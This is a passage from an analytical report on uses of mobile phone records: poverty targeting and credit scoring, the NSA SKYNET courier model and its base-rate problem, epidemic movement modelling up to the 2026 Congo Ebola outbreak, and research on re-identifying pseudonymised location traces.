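GiveDirectly calls its version of the method MobileAid. Its *Five things we’ve learned using mobile data and AI/ML to identify people* (2025) lists further studies in Bangladesh, Malawi, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Across Togo, Malawi and Bangladesh, it reports an AUC of 0.61 to 0.72 for phone scores, against 0.78 to 0.85 for proxy means tests. The Togo method reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with choosing by area, but GiveDirectly describes this as being 4–21% more accurate than the alternatives then available.

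The most detailed study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), compared three ways of finding the poorest 21% of households in part of Cox's Bazar district, Bangladesh, for a GiveDirectly programme that paid about $300 each to 22,000 households. The phone score identified 32% of the poorest households, meetings of community members identified 26%, and a proxy means test identified 52%. A random draw would have identified 21%. The households were hard to tell apart because they all lived in a small and mostly poor area.

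Phone scores are cheaper than a means test but less accurate, and the researchers calculated when the saving is worth the loss of accuracy. For a $5 million programme that screened 100,000 Bangladeshi households, a means test would cost $177,900 and phone scoring $46,600. Phone scoring would raise each payment from $229 to $236 but miss 20 more of every 100 of the poorest households, and the researchers concluded that the means test did more good.

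In Togo, phone scores came out slightly ahead in the same calculation, because the programme had to screen twice as many households on a similar budget and each interview cost more. The Togo comparison also left out households without a phone, which makes phone scores look better. The researchers estimate that phone scoring would be the better choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those that spread a small budget over a large population. The calculation counts the costs of screening and the benefits of cash, but not any harm from scoring people who never receive anything.

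GiveDirectly has moved towards combining phone-based and in-person enrolment. In Malawi it enrolled 35% of recipients through phone records and 65% in person, and halved the cost of each additional enrolment compared with enrolling everyone in person. In Kenya it is enrolling households in areas prone to flood and drought so that it can pay them when a warning comes. *Innovative data solutions for fragile and conflict-affected settings (FCAS)* (Ali, Donnat Gonzalez Holguera and colleagues, March 2026), a policy brief for the International Growth Centre, also recommends combining phone data with surveys, because many of the poorest people have no phone.

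The usual argument for phone scores in a crisis is speed, which they offer only if the system already exists. GiveDirectly reports that a new system takes 6 to 18 months to set up, compared with 4 to 6 months for its in-person programmes. This gives agencies a reason to seek ongoing access to phone records, which is harder to limit to one purpose than a single transfer of data.

### Deciding who gets credit

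Lenders face a similar problem because many people in low- and middle-income countries have no credit history. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2019) tested whether phone records could be used instead. They worked with a phone operator in a middle-income South American country. The operator wanted to move customers from prepaid to monthly billing, which would in effect give each about $30 of credit a month. It offered the plan to a wide range of customers. Of these, 7,068 accepted, and 11% of them failed to pay.

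The researchers calculated about 5,500 features from each customer's earlier calls and texts. They concentrated on behaviour with a plausible link to repayment, such as a monthly cycle in phone use, which may indicate a salary. They avoided features based on who a customer's contacts were because they were reluctant to let friends affect a customer's credit.

Standard phone-based models trained and tested on customers from the same period reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.77, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models based on credit bureau files. When trained on earlier customers and tested on later ones, as a real lender would have to do, the phone models fell to between 0.60 and 0.63. More cautious models, which compared only customers who had joined in the same week, scored about 0.6 in both tests. The credit bureau models scored 0.55 to 0.58 on the later customers, so the phone records kept a small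 advantage.

Among customers with a credit history, 8.3% of the half with better phone scores defaulted. If about 11% of all customers with a credit history defaulted, as in the full sample, then about 14% of the half with worse scores did. A lender that refused that half would turn away roughly six people who would have repaid for every one who would have defaulted.

After the pilot, the operator adopted a scoring system similar to the one the researchers had suggested. Lending of this kind was already common elsewhere. Björkegren and Grissen report that 27% of Kenyans had taken a digital loan by 2018. Some lenders get the data from mobile operators, while others use a smartphone app that asks permission to read the call history. Lenders rarely publish tests of their scores. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes the launch of a score that combines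 credit bureau data with phone metadata and text message logs. The score's promoter said it was 80% better than the competition at telling good borrowers from bad. Developers who spoke to the study's researchers described their early models as "expert guessing".

### Ranking suspected couriers in Pakistan

The security use is known mainly from one leak, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of US National Security Agency (NSA) slides dated June 2012. The slides describe an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders by looking for phones whose records resembled those of known couriers. The analysts scanned the records of about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They used 80 features of calling and travel, many of them similar to those used to estimate wealth.

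The Togo and NSA models differ mainly in their training labels. The Togo model learned from 8,915 interviews, while the NSA began with seven known couriers' phones. The analysts left out one phone at a time, trained a model on the other six and a random sample of Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the missing one. When they set the threshold so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. They then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

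Both rates are low, but they apply to 55 million phones. At 0.18%, the model would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones, a figure that Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also gives. At 0.008%, it would wrongly flag about 4,400. The number of people wrongly flagged would be somewhat lower because some people have more than one phone.

The share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers also depends on how many couriers there are. If the population contains N phones, of which c belong to couriers, and the model finds a fraction H of the couriers and wrongly flags a fraction F of everyone else, that share is

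cH / (cH + (N − c)F)

The slides give no estimate of c, so the table below tries three assumed values, with H at 50%.

| Assumed couriers | Couriers flagged | Share of flags that are correct, at 0.18% | Share of flags that are correct, at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

Even with the better model and 1,000 couriers, nine out of ten flagged phones would belong to people who are not couriers. This is the base-rate problem, in which the people sought are so rare that a small error rate among everyone else produces more false alarms than correct flags.

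An analyst could avoid thousands of false alarms by looking only at the highest scores, and the NSA examined its top 500. Of these, 21 were already under surveillance, far more than the 0.64 expected by chance, and the NSA presented this in the slides as a sign of being "on the right track". The result shows that the model picked out phones resembling those the agency already watched, but not that the owners of those 21 phones, or of the other 479, were couriers.

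According to the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. He often travelled to conflict areas to report, so his phone may well have moved like a courier's.

The error rates are doubtful. With seven couriers, "half" means three or four people. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the statistician Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the model. That article's title goes further than the slides, which describe their findings as preliminary and do not link a score to a strike. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that the agency may since have refined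 or dropped the method.

### What an error costs and who can contest it

In Novissi, the worst result of a wrong score was that a poor person missed a few monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50. That is serious for someone living on $1.25 a day, but the opposite error, paying someone slightly better off, hurt nobody directly. A wrong credit score can hurt applicants either way, by denying them a loan or by getting them one they can't repay. The South American operator cut off customers who were more than 15 days late and reported them to the credit bureau. A person wrongly marked as a courier could, among other harms, be put under surveillance, detained, or killed if the mark feeds into a decision to strike.

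When a phone score is used to find a rarer group, a larger share of the people it selects are the wrong ones. In rural Togo, about 47% of the people the score selected were among the poorest 29%, and the figure was that high largely because so many people qualified. If the same model were used to look for one person in 50,000, almost everyone it selected would be the wrong person.

People can appeal a decision only if they know about it. Novissi applicants knew they had applied. A customer may not know that an operator has decided not to offer them credit, and people on an intelligence agency's list are not supposed to know they are on it. One American, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued because he believed his government was trying to kill him. The judge dismissed the case after the government argued that it would expose military secrets, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*.

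Even applicants who know they were scored will find the result hard to challenge. Someone rejected by a means test can point out that the family does not own the motorcycle listed on the form, but a score built from several hundred features of phone use contains no single fact that an applicant could correct. The practical remedy is to offer a way to assess applicants without the score, such as a home visit, though this brings back some of the cost that the score was meant to save.

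All three uses leave room for function creep, the use of data for purposes beyond the one for which access was granted. An operator can sell a credit score to other lenders, and a government that holds poverty scores can use them for taxes or policing. The features are even easier to reuse, since a new purpose needs only new training labels, and the NSA started with seven labels. The number of people in the file therefore matters as much as the purpose stated in the agreement. Novissi's model scored every subscriber on both of Togo's networks. For the Bangladesh study, the operators' staff extracted features only for surveyed households that had consented, so the study created no file on the operators' other customers.

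## Tracking movement and disease with phone records

A health ministry trying to predict where an infection will appear next needs to know how many people travel from one area to another, not a score for each subscriber. Analysts put these counts in an origin-destination matrix, a table with a row for each area people leave and a column for each area they reach.

### From tower records to a table of trips

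Analysts first group towers into areas, such as districts or health zones, because a phone can switch between neighbouring towers without moving, which would otherwise look like travel. They then use each phone's night-time connections to assign its subscriber a home area. For A41F, the invented subscriber from the first section, this is the area around tower 118.

The next step is to decide what counts as a trip. One common rule counts a trip whenever a phone's main area changes from one day to the next. Another counts only nights away from home. A41F's daily journey to tower 204 produces two trips a day if the analyst looks hour by hour, but none if the analyst looks only at nights. The choice should depend on the disease. Nights matter most for malaria because the mosquitoes that carry it bite mostly after dark, but a respiratory virus can spread during an afternoon visit.

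Adding up the trips gives the matrix. The example below uses invented numbers and covers three districts on one Tuesday. It includes the 412 trips from North, the district around tower 118, to Centre, the district around tower 204.

| From | To North | To Centre | To South |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | – | 412 | 35 |
| Centre | 398 | – | 120 |
| South | 31 | 126 | – |

These are trips by one operator's subscribers, so analysts scale them up to the whole population. The simplest correction multiplies each row by a weight, which is the area's population divided by the number of subscribers who live there. If North has 40,000 residents and 8,000 of them are in the records, the weight is 5 and the 412 trips become 2,060.

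That correction assumes that people without phones travel as often as people with them. If North's other 32,000 residents travel half as often, the true figure is about 1,240 trips, and the correction overstates it by two-thirds. Only a survey of both groups' travel can show which figure is closer.

### From trips to infections

The number of infected people arriving in an area is roughly the number of trips multiplied by the prevalence at the origin, meaning the share of people there who are infected. For trips T from area i to area j, and prevalence p in area i:

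infected arrivals in j = Σ T(i→j) × p(i), added up over all origins i

If 10,000 people travel from an area with 5% prevalence, they carry about 500 infections. If 500 people travel from an area with 1% prevalence, they carry about 5. A control programme with money for one route should work on the first, but it needs maps of both prevalence and travel to identify it.

For a rare disease, the same product can be used to estimate the probability that at least one infected person arrives. Suppose two people in 10,000 at the origin have Ebola and 500 people travel. The expected number of infected arrivals is 0.1, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%.

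Tracking malaria requires a second calculation, because residents can also pick up the parasite while away and carry it home. Their risk depends on how many nights they spend in a high-risk area. In *The use of mobile phone data*, Tatem, Qiu and colleagues (2009) combined phone records with malaria maps to estimate how many infections Zanzibar's residents brought back, when the islands were considering a campaign to eliminate the disease.

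### Malaria in Kenya and dengue in Pakistan

Wesolowski, Eagle and colleagues (2012) applied the method to a whole country in *Quantifying the Impact of Human Mobility on Malaria*. They took every call and text that 14.8 million Kenyan subscribers made between June 2008 and June 2009 and located each at one of 11,920 towers in 692 settlements. Whenever a subscriber left their main settlement, the researchers recorded the destination and the length of the stay. They then used a map of malaria prevalence to estimate the probability that a resident was infected and the daily probability that a visitor would become infected.

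The researchers estimated that the Lake Victoria region in the west was a major source of malaria infections carried elsewhere, many of them to Nairobi. Nairobi has little malaria transmission of its own, so the result suggests spending on control around the lake, where people become infected. The researchers did not test any travellers, so an error in the prevalence map would affect these estimates.

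Dengue had circulated in Karachi, in southern Pakistan, for decades, but large epidemics in the country's north-east began only in 2011. In *Impact of Human Mobility on the Emergence of Dengue Epidemics in Pakistan* (2015), Wesolowski and colleagues used the movements of about 40 million phone subscribers to estimate when infected travellers would reach each area, and climate data to estimate whether mosquitoes there could pass the virus on. When they compared the results with reported cases from a large outbreak in 2013, the model had predicted where and when the disease spread, both in places with recent epidemics and in places that dengue was only just reaching.

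The method is less dependable inside a city. *Inferences about spatiotemporal variation in dengue virus transmission* examined 35,348 confirmed and suspected dengue cases in Lahore from 2011 to 2014, using geolocated tweets to measure movement between the city's ten towns. Its conclusions about where transmission was strongest depended on the researchers' assumptions about movement. Only about 1% of residents posted geolocated tweets, so tweets provide much less data than phone records, but a city-level model built on CDRs also requires such assumptions.

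Movement matters less for some infections. Isdory, Mureithi and Sumpter (2015), in *The Impact of Human Mobility on HIV Transmission in Kenya*, added movement data from phone records to a model of HIV and found that travel between regions had only a small effect on the total number of cases. It mainly carried infection from regions with a lot of HIV to regions with little.

### Displacement and cholera in Haiti

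After Haiti's January 2010 earthquake, nobody knew how many people had left Port-au-Prince or where they had gone. In *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements*, Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues (2011) traced these movements using records from the country's largest mobile operator, covering six weeks before the earthquake and about five months after it. They estimated a net outflow equal to 20% of the city's population.

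The researchers had a good benchmark in a later UN Population Fund survey of 2,500 households. *Can Mobile Phone Data Improve Emergency Response to Natural Disasters?*, a commentary on the study, notes that the phone estimates came much closer to the survey than the improvised figures relief agencies had used. The records covered 2.8 million phones, but the analysis kept only the 1.9 million SIM cards with calls both before the earthquake and in the last month of the study, which excluded people who died, lost their phone or changed number. A systematic review, *The effects of mobile health on emergency care*, graded the study's evidence "very low" on a scale widely used in medicine.

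The researchers obtained the earthquake records only afterwards, so their estimates could not guide the relief effort. When cholera broke out that October, the same team sent out reports on people's movements out of the affected area within 12 hours of receiving the data.

*Using Mobile Phone Data to Predict the Spatial Spread of Cholera* (Bengtsson, Gaudart and colleagues, 2015) later tested whether such reports could have predicted the epidemic's path. The study divided Haiti into 78 areas and used the movements of 2.9 million SIM cards to calculate each area's "infectious pressure", which rises with the number of cases elsewhere and the number of travellers arriving from those places. Areas with higher pressure were more likely to have an outbreak within seven days.

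The researchers compared this with two gravity models, which need no phone data. A gravity model assumes that travel between two places grows with their populations and shrinks with the distance between them, for example

trips = k × (population of i × population of j) / distance^γ

where k and γ are numbers the analyst fits to data. The phone model had an AUC, the measure used in the previous section, of 0.79, against 0.66 and 0.74 for the gravity models. The comparison favoured the gravity models, because the researchers had fitted them to the complete record of the epidemic, which nobody had while it was spreading. Even so, the better of the two came within 0.05 of the phone model.

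### Covid-19 in China

*Assessing spatial transmission risk of respiratory infectious diseases across cities* (2026) describes a simulation that used data on travel between Chinese cities and was tested against three Covid-19 outbreaks. The predicted and actual dates of each city's first case had correlations of 0.68 and 0.76. Travel data also identified where an outbreak had started more accurately than distance did.

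The test covers first arrivals, not the size of the epidemics that followed, so it supports using travel data to decide which cities to warn but not to estimate how many hospital beds they will need. The travel data also date from China's "zero-Covid" period, when the authorities heavily restricted movement, and the researchers caution that the figures may not hold elsewhere. This caution applies especially to a poor country where many people have no phone.

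### The argument over Ebola, 2014–2015

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa set off a public dispute over this research. In *Containing the Ebola Outbreak*, Wesolowski, Buckee and colleagues (2014) argued that mobile operators had up-to-date information on how the affected areas were connected and how travel was changing as governments closed roads, but that almost none of it reached health agencies. They called for agreed procedures to share it quickly in emergencies.

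In 2016 Sean McDonald, a lawyer who then ran the messaging company FrontlineSMS, published the best-known objection, *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster*, which focuses on Liberia. He argued that the people asking for records had no sound legal basis for getting them without subscribers' consent, and that an emergency did not create one. He also doubted that the records would help. Researchers had tested their models on diseases such as mosquito-borne malaria and waterborne cholera, whereas Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is sick or has died. A phone record shows that two people were near the same tower, but in the countryside they may have been several kilometres apart.

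Supporters of access could answer the second objection by noting that Ebola passes between people by touch but reaches a new district when an infected person travels there. Counting travellers does not require knowing whom they touched. On privacy, supporters could point to the GSMA's 2014 guidelines, under which operators would replace phone numbers with codes, analyse the records on their own systems and release only results that identified nobody.

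These answers do not fully resolve McDonald's legal objection, because coding and analysing the records are themselves uses that subscribers had not agreed to. Liberia's rules kept the records with the operators, while Guinea and Sierra Leone allowed some sharing. The epidemic ended without a clear test of whether the data would have helped.

### Ebola in Congo, 2026

That test came in 2026, when the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo on 15 May. Bundibugyo is a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. By mid-November the outbreak had caused 11,463 cases and 5,597 deaths, according to *Human travel drove Ebola spread in DR Congo, outbreak reconstruction suggests*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

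Flowminder had had an arrangement with Vodacom Congo, the country's largest operator, since 2018, and published its first analysis 13 days after the declaration. Flowminder's *Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara* (2026) estimates the rows of an origin-destination matrix for the three health zones with most of the cases. Analysts selected all subscribers whose phones appeared in those zones between 3 and 23 April, several hundred thousand people, and followed them for the next 30 days. The phones of 22% appeared in the neighbouring zone of Lita, about 1% in Beni, 0.35% in the main zone of the distant river port of Kisangani, and 0.13% in each of two zones in the capital, Kinshasa.

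Eight of the ten other zones with confirmed cases at that point were among the 30 most common destinations. Lita, the most common destination, had no cases, and Flowminder advised health officials to check whether surveillance there was working. Within a month Lita had a confirmed case.

The first report counted a subscriber who passed through a zone for an hour the same as one who stayed for three weeks. An updated analysis, Flowminder's *Supporting surveillance and response priorities for the 2026 DRC Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), measured the average number of days each person spent in a zone between 18 May and 8 June. The average was 1.09 of the 22 days in Lita, about 5% of everyone's time, and 0.018 days in Kisangani's main zone, or 18 days for every 1,000 people followed. The analysts also added a fourth zone to the original group, in Ituri province, and followed a separate group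 from three zones in neighbouring Nord-Kivu. They counted how many destinations had confirmed cases by 25 June.

| Rank among destinations | Zones with cases, Ituri group | Zones with cases, Nord-Kivu group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 21 (70%) | 14 (47%) |
| 31–60 | 6 (20%) | 8 (27%) |

The drop between the two rows shows that the ranking is informative, but it probably exaggerates how much the phone records added. The nine highest-ranked destinations for the Ituri group are all in Ituri, and an official with a road map would have named several of them. Some zones in the top 30 had cases before Flowminder published the ranking. If health workers tested more people in the flagged zones, they would also have found more cases there.

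*Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, *Science*, November 2026) offers a stronger test, using movement data from March, before anyone had recognised the outbreak. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, reports in *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?* that these data were highly predictive of which zones later had infections, while a zone's population was not. Two of the senior researchers told CIDRAP that the data had predicted the virus's next locations "almost perfectly".

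This weakens McDonald's argument that phone records would be of little use against Ebola, at least for predicting where it will spread. But Ebengo and colleagues also found that publicly available travel times identified the zones at risk with considerable accuracy. A regulator deciding whether an operator should open its records would want to know how much they add to such free data, and the Haitian cholera study suggests that the gain can be modest.

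### What decisions changed

An outbreak prediction is only useful if someone acts on it. The Kenyan and Pakistani studies and the 2015 cholera study were all retrospective, so none could show a health service changing its response. There is evidence that the 2010 Haitian cholera reports went out quickly, but not of what readers did with them.

Kisangani in 2026 is the clearest case of phone data changing a decision. The city does not border the original outbreak area, but it connects the east and west of the country by river. In Reuters' *Health officials turn to mobile-phone data to track Ebola spread in Congo* (2026), Olivier Le Polain, who leads outbreak analysis for emergencies at the World Health Organization, says the risk there was "not a huge surprise". But by mid-June the data showed that the virus could arrive faster than his colleagues had thought, and they strengthened operations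 before the city's first cases. The data therefore affected when the agency acted more than where. His account is the only evidence, and his organisation works with Flowminder. It is unknown whether the early start reduced cases in Kisangani.

Reuters describes this as the first use of the approach in an Ebola response, but Colquhoun and colleagues list West Africa among earlier uses of phone data. Both could be right if the West African analyses informed researchers more than responders.

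REACH (2026), a humanitarian mapping initiative, combined Flowminder's figures with counts of travellers at the borders with Uganda and South Sudan. In a further analysis in July, Flowminder (2026) traced where people who had been in Kisangani between 4 and 17 May had travelled by 8 June. Of their 50 main destinations, 15 were in Kinshasa province.

Schroeder, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the data available a month into the outbreak and found that several risk models already used Flowminder's flows, but could not find a clear link between those models' forecasts and the delivery of protective equipment and other supplies. About half of the affected zones had no structure for coordinating the response, and better forecasts cannot help much where nobody can act on them.

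### Where the tables go wrong

**Sparse records.** People who rarely use their phones leave gaps that analysts have to fill. Flowminder's June analysis assumes that a phone stays where it last connected for up to three days. A subscriber who calls from Bunia on Monday, leaves on Tuesday and next calls from Lita on Friday is therefore counted in Bunia until Thursday, so the virus's possible arrival appears in the records three days late. Of the country's 519 health zones, 66 had no reliable data at all, including three in Ituri and two in Nord-Kivu. Flowminder warns that these zones' absence from the ranking does not mean they are at low risk.

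*The Impact of Biases in Mobile Phone Ownership on Estimates of Human Mobility* (Wesolowski et al., 2013) compared the Kenyan records with a national survey. Phone owners were richer than other people and differed in where they lived, but these differences had surprisingly little effect on the estimates of movement. The finding is reassuring about broad patterns in one country, but it is weaker evidence about particular groups, such as young children, who are the most likely to die of malaria and do not own phones.

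In Congo, Flowminder normally uses surveys to correct its monthly estimates, but the Ebola figures cover only subscribers of Vodacom, which has nearly 35% of the national market. Women made up 59% of confirmed cases in the early weeks, according to CIDRAP. If fewer women than men own phones in the affected provinces, as in rural Togo, the figures reflect men's travel better than women's.

The matrix gives only the number of trips, so prevalence has to come from testing. In Nord-Kivu, Flowminder could measure travel out of the province but declined to estimate how much infection travellers were carrying, because testing was so limited. If an area has three times as many infections as officials have recorded, the estimate of infected arrivals from that area is too low by the same factor, however good the phone data are.

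**Movement that does not match infection.** The formula assumes that travellers are as likely to be infected as the people who stay behind, but illness changes who travels. All 15 imported cases that Uganda had confirmed by 21 June 2026 were Congolese people who had crossed the border to seek medical care, so multiplying ordinary cross-border traffic by prevalence would have understated the risk. For other diseases the formula can overstate the risk, because people who feel very ill often stay at home. Some infections also spread without travellers. In 2010 cholera spread down Haiti's Artibonite river in the water, and phone records would not have shown this.

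Congolese operators' records also stop showing most people's movements once they leave the country, which is why REACH needed counts from the borders.

### Why totals are enough

Every use in this section, from displacement to Ebola, needs only aggregate data. The formula uses the number of trips between two areas, not the name, phone number or code of anyone who made them. Ministries can therefore get the full benefit of the method without receiving any subscriber's records. A later section covers whether totals can still reveal facts about individuals.

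Producing the totals still requires individual records. Flowminder calls the Congolese data "anonymised" in its main text and, more accurately, "pseudonymised" in its acknowledgements. Its analysts followed people for weeks, creating a list within Vodacom's systems of SIM cards that had been in an Ebola area. Vodacom could in principle match the codes to phone numbers. Flowminder says that no individual-level data left Vodacom's premises. That restriction matters because an official could use the same list to find and quarantine travellers, or a landlord could use it to avoid them. Even a well-meant text warning to people who had visited the area would require their numbers and would be a new use of the data.

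The *Science* study also suggests that emergency access may be less urgent. Its movement data came from March, before the outbreak had a name, and still predicted where the virus went. An operator could produce a movement matrix every month under ordinary rules and have it ready when an outbreak begins. Flowminder already publishes monthly population and relocation estimates for Congo. A monthly matrix would miss sudden changes, such as people fleeing an outbreak or a government closing roads. Officials might reasonably ask for newer totals then, but they still wouldn't need the individual records.

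## How records without names are traced to people

Re-identification means linking a record without a name to a known person. Vodacom could match the codes on Flowminder's list to phone numbers because it held the key. Someone without the key has to work from the records themselves, but a handful of entries under one code can be enough to identify the person.

### Counting who is unique

Researchers measure how exposed a dataset is by its unicity, the share of people in it whose trace is the only one that matches a given number of known points, each a place and a time. The table below uses invented data to show which towers six subscribers used at three times on the same day. A41F is the subscriber from the first section.

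| Subscriber | 05:00–06:00 | 13:00–14:00 | 21:00–22:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A41F | 118 | 204 | 118 |
| 5D07 | 118 | 204 | 163 |
| 8E2B | 118 | 163 | 118 |
| B96C | 163 | 204 | 118 |
| D3F4 | 163 | 163 | 163 |
| 19AE | 204 | 204 | 163 |

Suppose an attacker knows only which tower each person used between five and six in the morning. Three subscribers used tower 118 and two used tower 163, so only 19AE is unique. Adding the lunchtime tower makes four of the six unique, and only A41F and 5D07 still match. The evening tower separates those two, so three points make all six unique.

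Attackers can't usually choose which times they know about, so the formal measure picks the points at random. For p known points,

unicity ε(p) = draws that match exactly one trace / all draws

where a draw means picking a subscriber and then p points from that subscriber's trace. The table allows 18 draws of one point, and only one of them (19AE in the morning) matches a single trace, so ε(1) is 6%. Ten of the 18 possible draws of two points match a single trace, which makes ε(2) 56%, and ε(3) is 100%. Nothing about A41F's day is unusual, and any two of A41F's points also fit somebody else, but all three together fit only A41F.

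One point is enough to single out 19AE's row, but the table does not show who 19AE is. To find out, an attacker also needs outside information about a known person, such as a dated photograph, a post with a location, or the memory of seeing someone on the phone. A man who knows that his neighbour took a call near tower 204 soon after five that morning can pick out 19AE's row, and then learns where the neighbour was at lunchtime and in the evening. Unicity measures how many such facts he needs, but not how likely he is to have them. With CDRs, a sighting also helps only if the phone made or received a call or text at about that time.

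### Whether a large crowd hides people

The best-known measurement is in *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), which used fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records gave locations by the hour and to the nearest antenna, and four of these points were enough to single out 95% of the people. When the researchers made the places and times coarser, the share of people who could be singled out (unicity) fell only as about the 1/10 power of the resolution. Records ten times coarser would therefore keep about 79% of their unicity (10^−0.1). Halving unicity would take records about 1,000 times coarser, if the rule held that far.

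A national operator can have many more than 1.5 million subscribers, and a person who stands out in a small dataset might blend into a large one. The dispute over this began with a study of credit card records. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) found that four purchases were enough to single out 90% of 1.1 million cardholders. El Emam, a specialist in de-identification, replied in *On re-identification not really unique in the shopping mall*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He objected that the study treated being unique as the same as being re-identified. He also argued that the 1.1 million were probably a 5% sample of about 22 million adults, and that people who were unique in the sample might not be unique among all 22 million.

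The arithmetic behind his second point is simple. Suppose a share α of the whole population is unique and everyone else has exactly one double. If the sample contains a share f of the population, a person with a double looks unique whenever the double is outside the sample, which happens with probability 1 − f. So

unicity in the sample = α + (1 − α)(1 − f) = 1 − f(1 − α)

If a sample covers 5% of a population, 95% of the people in it can be unique within the sample even though nobody is unique in the whole population. El Emam ran a simulation of this kind and concluded that less than 1% of the population was probably unique based on four purchases.

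El Emam was right that a sample can exaggerate unicity, but his figure depends on the assumption that people are either unique or one of an exact pair. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested his method on CDRs. Two points singled out 86% of a sample of 200,000 people. For the full 1 million people, of whom the sample is a fifth, his method gives 1 − (1 − 0.86)/0.2, or 30%, but the measured figure was about 70%. The researchers, one of whom had co-written the credit card study, also proved that the method always gives the lowest estimate the sample allows.

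One study used data on 1 million people over three months, with locations recorded by the hour and to about one square kilometre. Three points, each a known place and time, were enough to single out 98% of people in a group of 100,000 and 93% of the full million. Four points singled out 98% of the million.

A model for larger populations gives each simulated person ten neighbouring towers, a number of records, and times of day that follow the patterns in the real data. It estimated that four points, each a place and a time, would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million.

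#### The convexity argument

To find a minimum that did not depend on this model, the researchers also proved that unicity is a convex function of the number of people, which means it falls more and more slowly as the dataset grows.

Let q be the probability that a random other person's trace contains all the points chosen from one person's trace. In a dataset of N people, the probability that nobody else matches is (1 − q)^(N − 1). Each additional person lowers this probability by less than the one before, so its curve is convex. Unicity is an average of many such curves, so it is also convex.

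A convex curve never drops below a straight line that touches it. The researchers could therefore measure how fast unicity was falling at 1 million people and extend that slope as a straight line:

ε(N) ≥ ε(1 million) + (N − 1 million) × slope at 1 million

With four points, the line gives at least 73% among 20 million people and at least 22% among 60 million. With five points, it gives at least 87% among 60 million.

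The proof assumes that all traces come from the same underlying distribution, so a larger dataset means more people from the same country and not a new region. It also assumes that traces are independent of one another. Families who travel together break this second assumption, but the researchers expect this to matter little in a large dataset.

The bound also relies on a slope measured between 900,000 and 1 million people and then extended to 60 million. If the true slope were half a percentage point per million people steeper, the 22% bound would disappear. The model's estimate of 93% for 60 million people is inconsistent with the paper's figure of 99% for 20 million. A curve through both would lose at most one point by 20 million and six more by 60 million, so it would not be convex, and at least one of the figures must be wrong.

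Neither problem makes the estimate of 1% credible. When the researchers varied the model's inputs widely, the share of 20 million people who could be singled out by four data points averaged 88% and never fell below 43%. They also note that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts a re-identification risk of at most 5%.

#### A test on more than 30 million people

*There goes Wally* (Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2018) measured unicity directly in one operator's records of more than 30 million subscribers for a single day. The records were signalling data and averaged 279 events per person, about 1% of which were calls and texts. The researchers drew points from the records of 30,000 random subscribers and searched for matches among everyone else.

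When the records were precise to five minutes and 200 metres, four points singled out 95% of people. With hourly times, four points singled out 35%, though ten points still singled out 81%. With five-minute times and locations blurred to one kilometre, four points singled out 92%. To reduce the share singled out by ten points to about 1%, the researchers had to round times to the hour and places to 125 kilometres, which would make the records useless for most purposes.

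The table compares these results with the phone studies above and with *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2018), which analysed a week of records from Shanghai.

| Study | People | Period | Precision | Known points | Share unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Montjoye and colleagues | 1.5 million | 15 months | 1 hour, nearest antenna | 4 | 95% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues | 1 million | 3 months | 1 hour, about 1 km² | 4 | 98% |
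| Wang and colleagues | 2.2 million | 1 week | 1 hour, 1 km | 5 | over 75% |
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | over 30 million | 1 day | 1 hour, 200 m | 4 | 35% |
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | over 30 million | 1 day | 5 minutes, 200 m | 4 | 95% |

The length of the period the records cover probably matters as much as the number of people. In a single day of signalling data, most phones appear in many of the 24 hourly slots, so several people may fit any four points. Over several months, the four points usually fall on different days, and few people share all of them. Giving an analyst one day of hourly records therefore exposes subscribers much less than giving them a year of records.

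Unicity also varies from person to person. In a test with three points, Pyrgelis and colleagues compared subscribers who were always singled out with those who almost never were. The first group had been recorded in an average of 17 places that day, and the second in about six. A trader who travels between towns is therefore easier to pick out than a neighbour who stays at home. People were also easier to identify from points in quiet places than in busy ones, and from points during working hours than at night.

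### From a unique trace to a name

Most of these studies drew the known points from the same records they were searching, so the points always matched perfectly. Wang and colleagues instead used outside information. A Chinese operator supplied a week of coded records for 2,161,500 subscribers in Shanghai, and the researchers tried to match them to locations that the app of the social network Weibo had reported for 56,683 of the same people. The operator also provided a coded list of the true matches, so the researchers could check their results without learning anyone's name.

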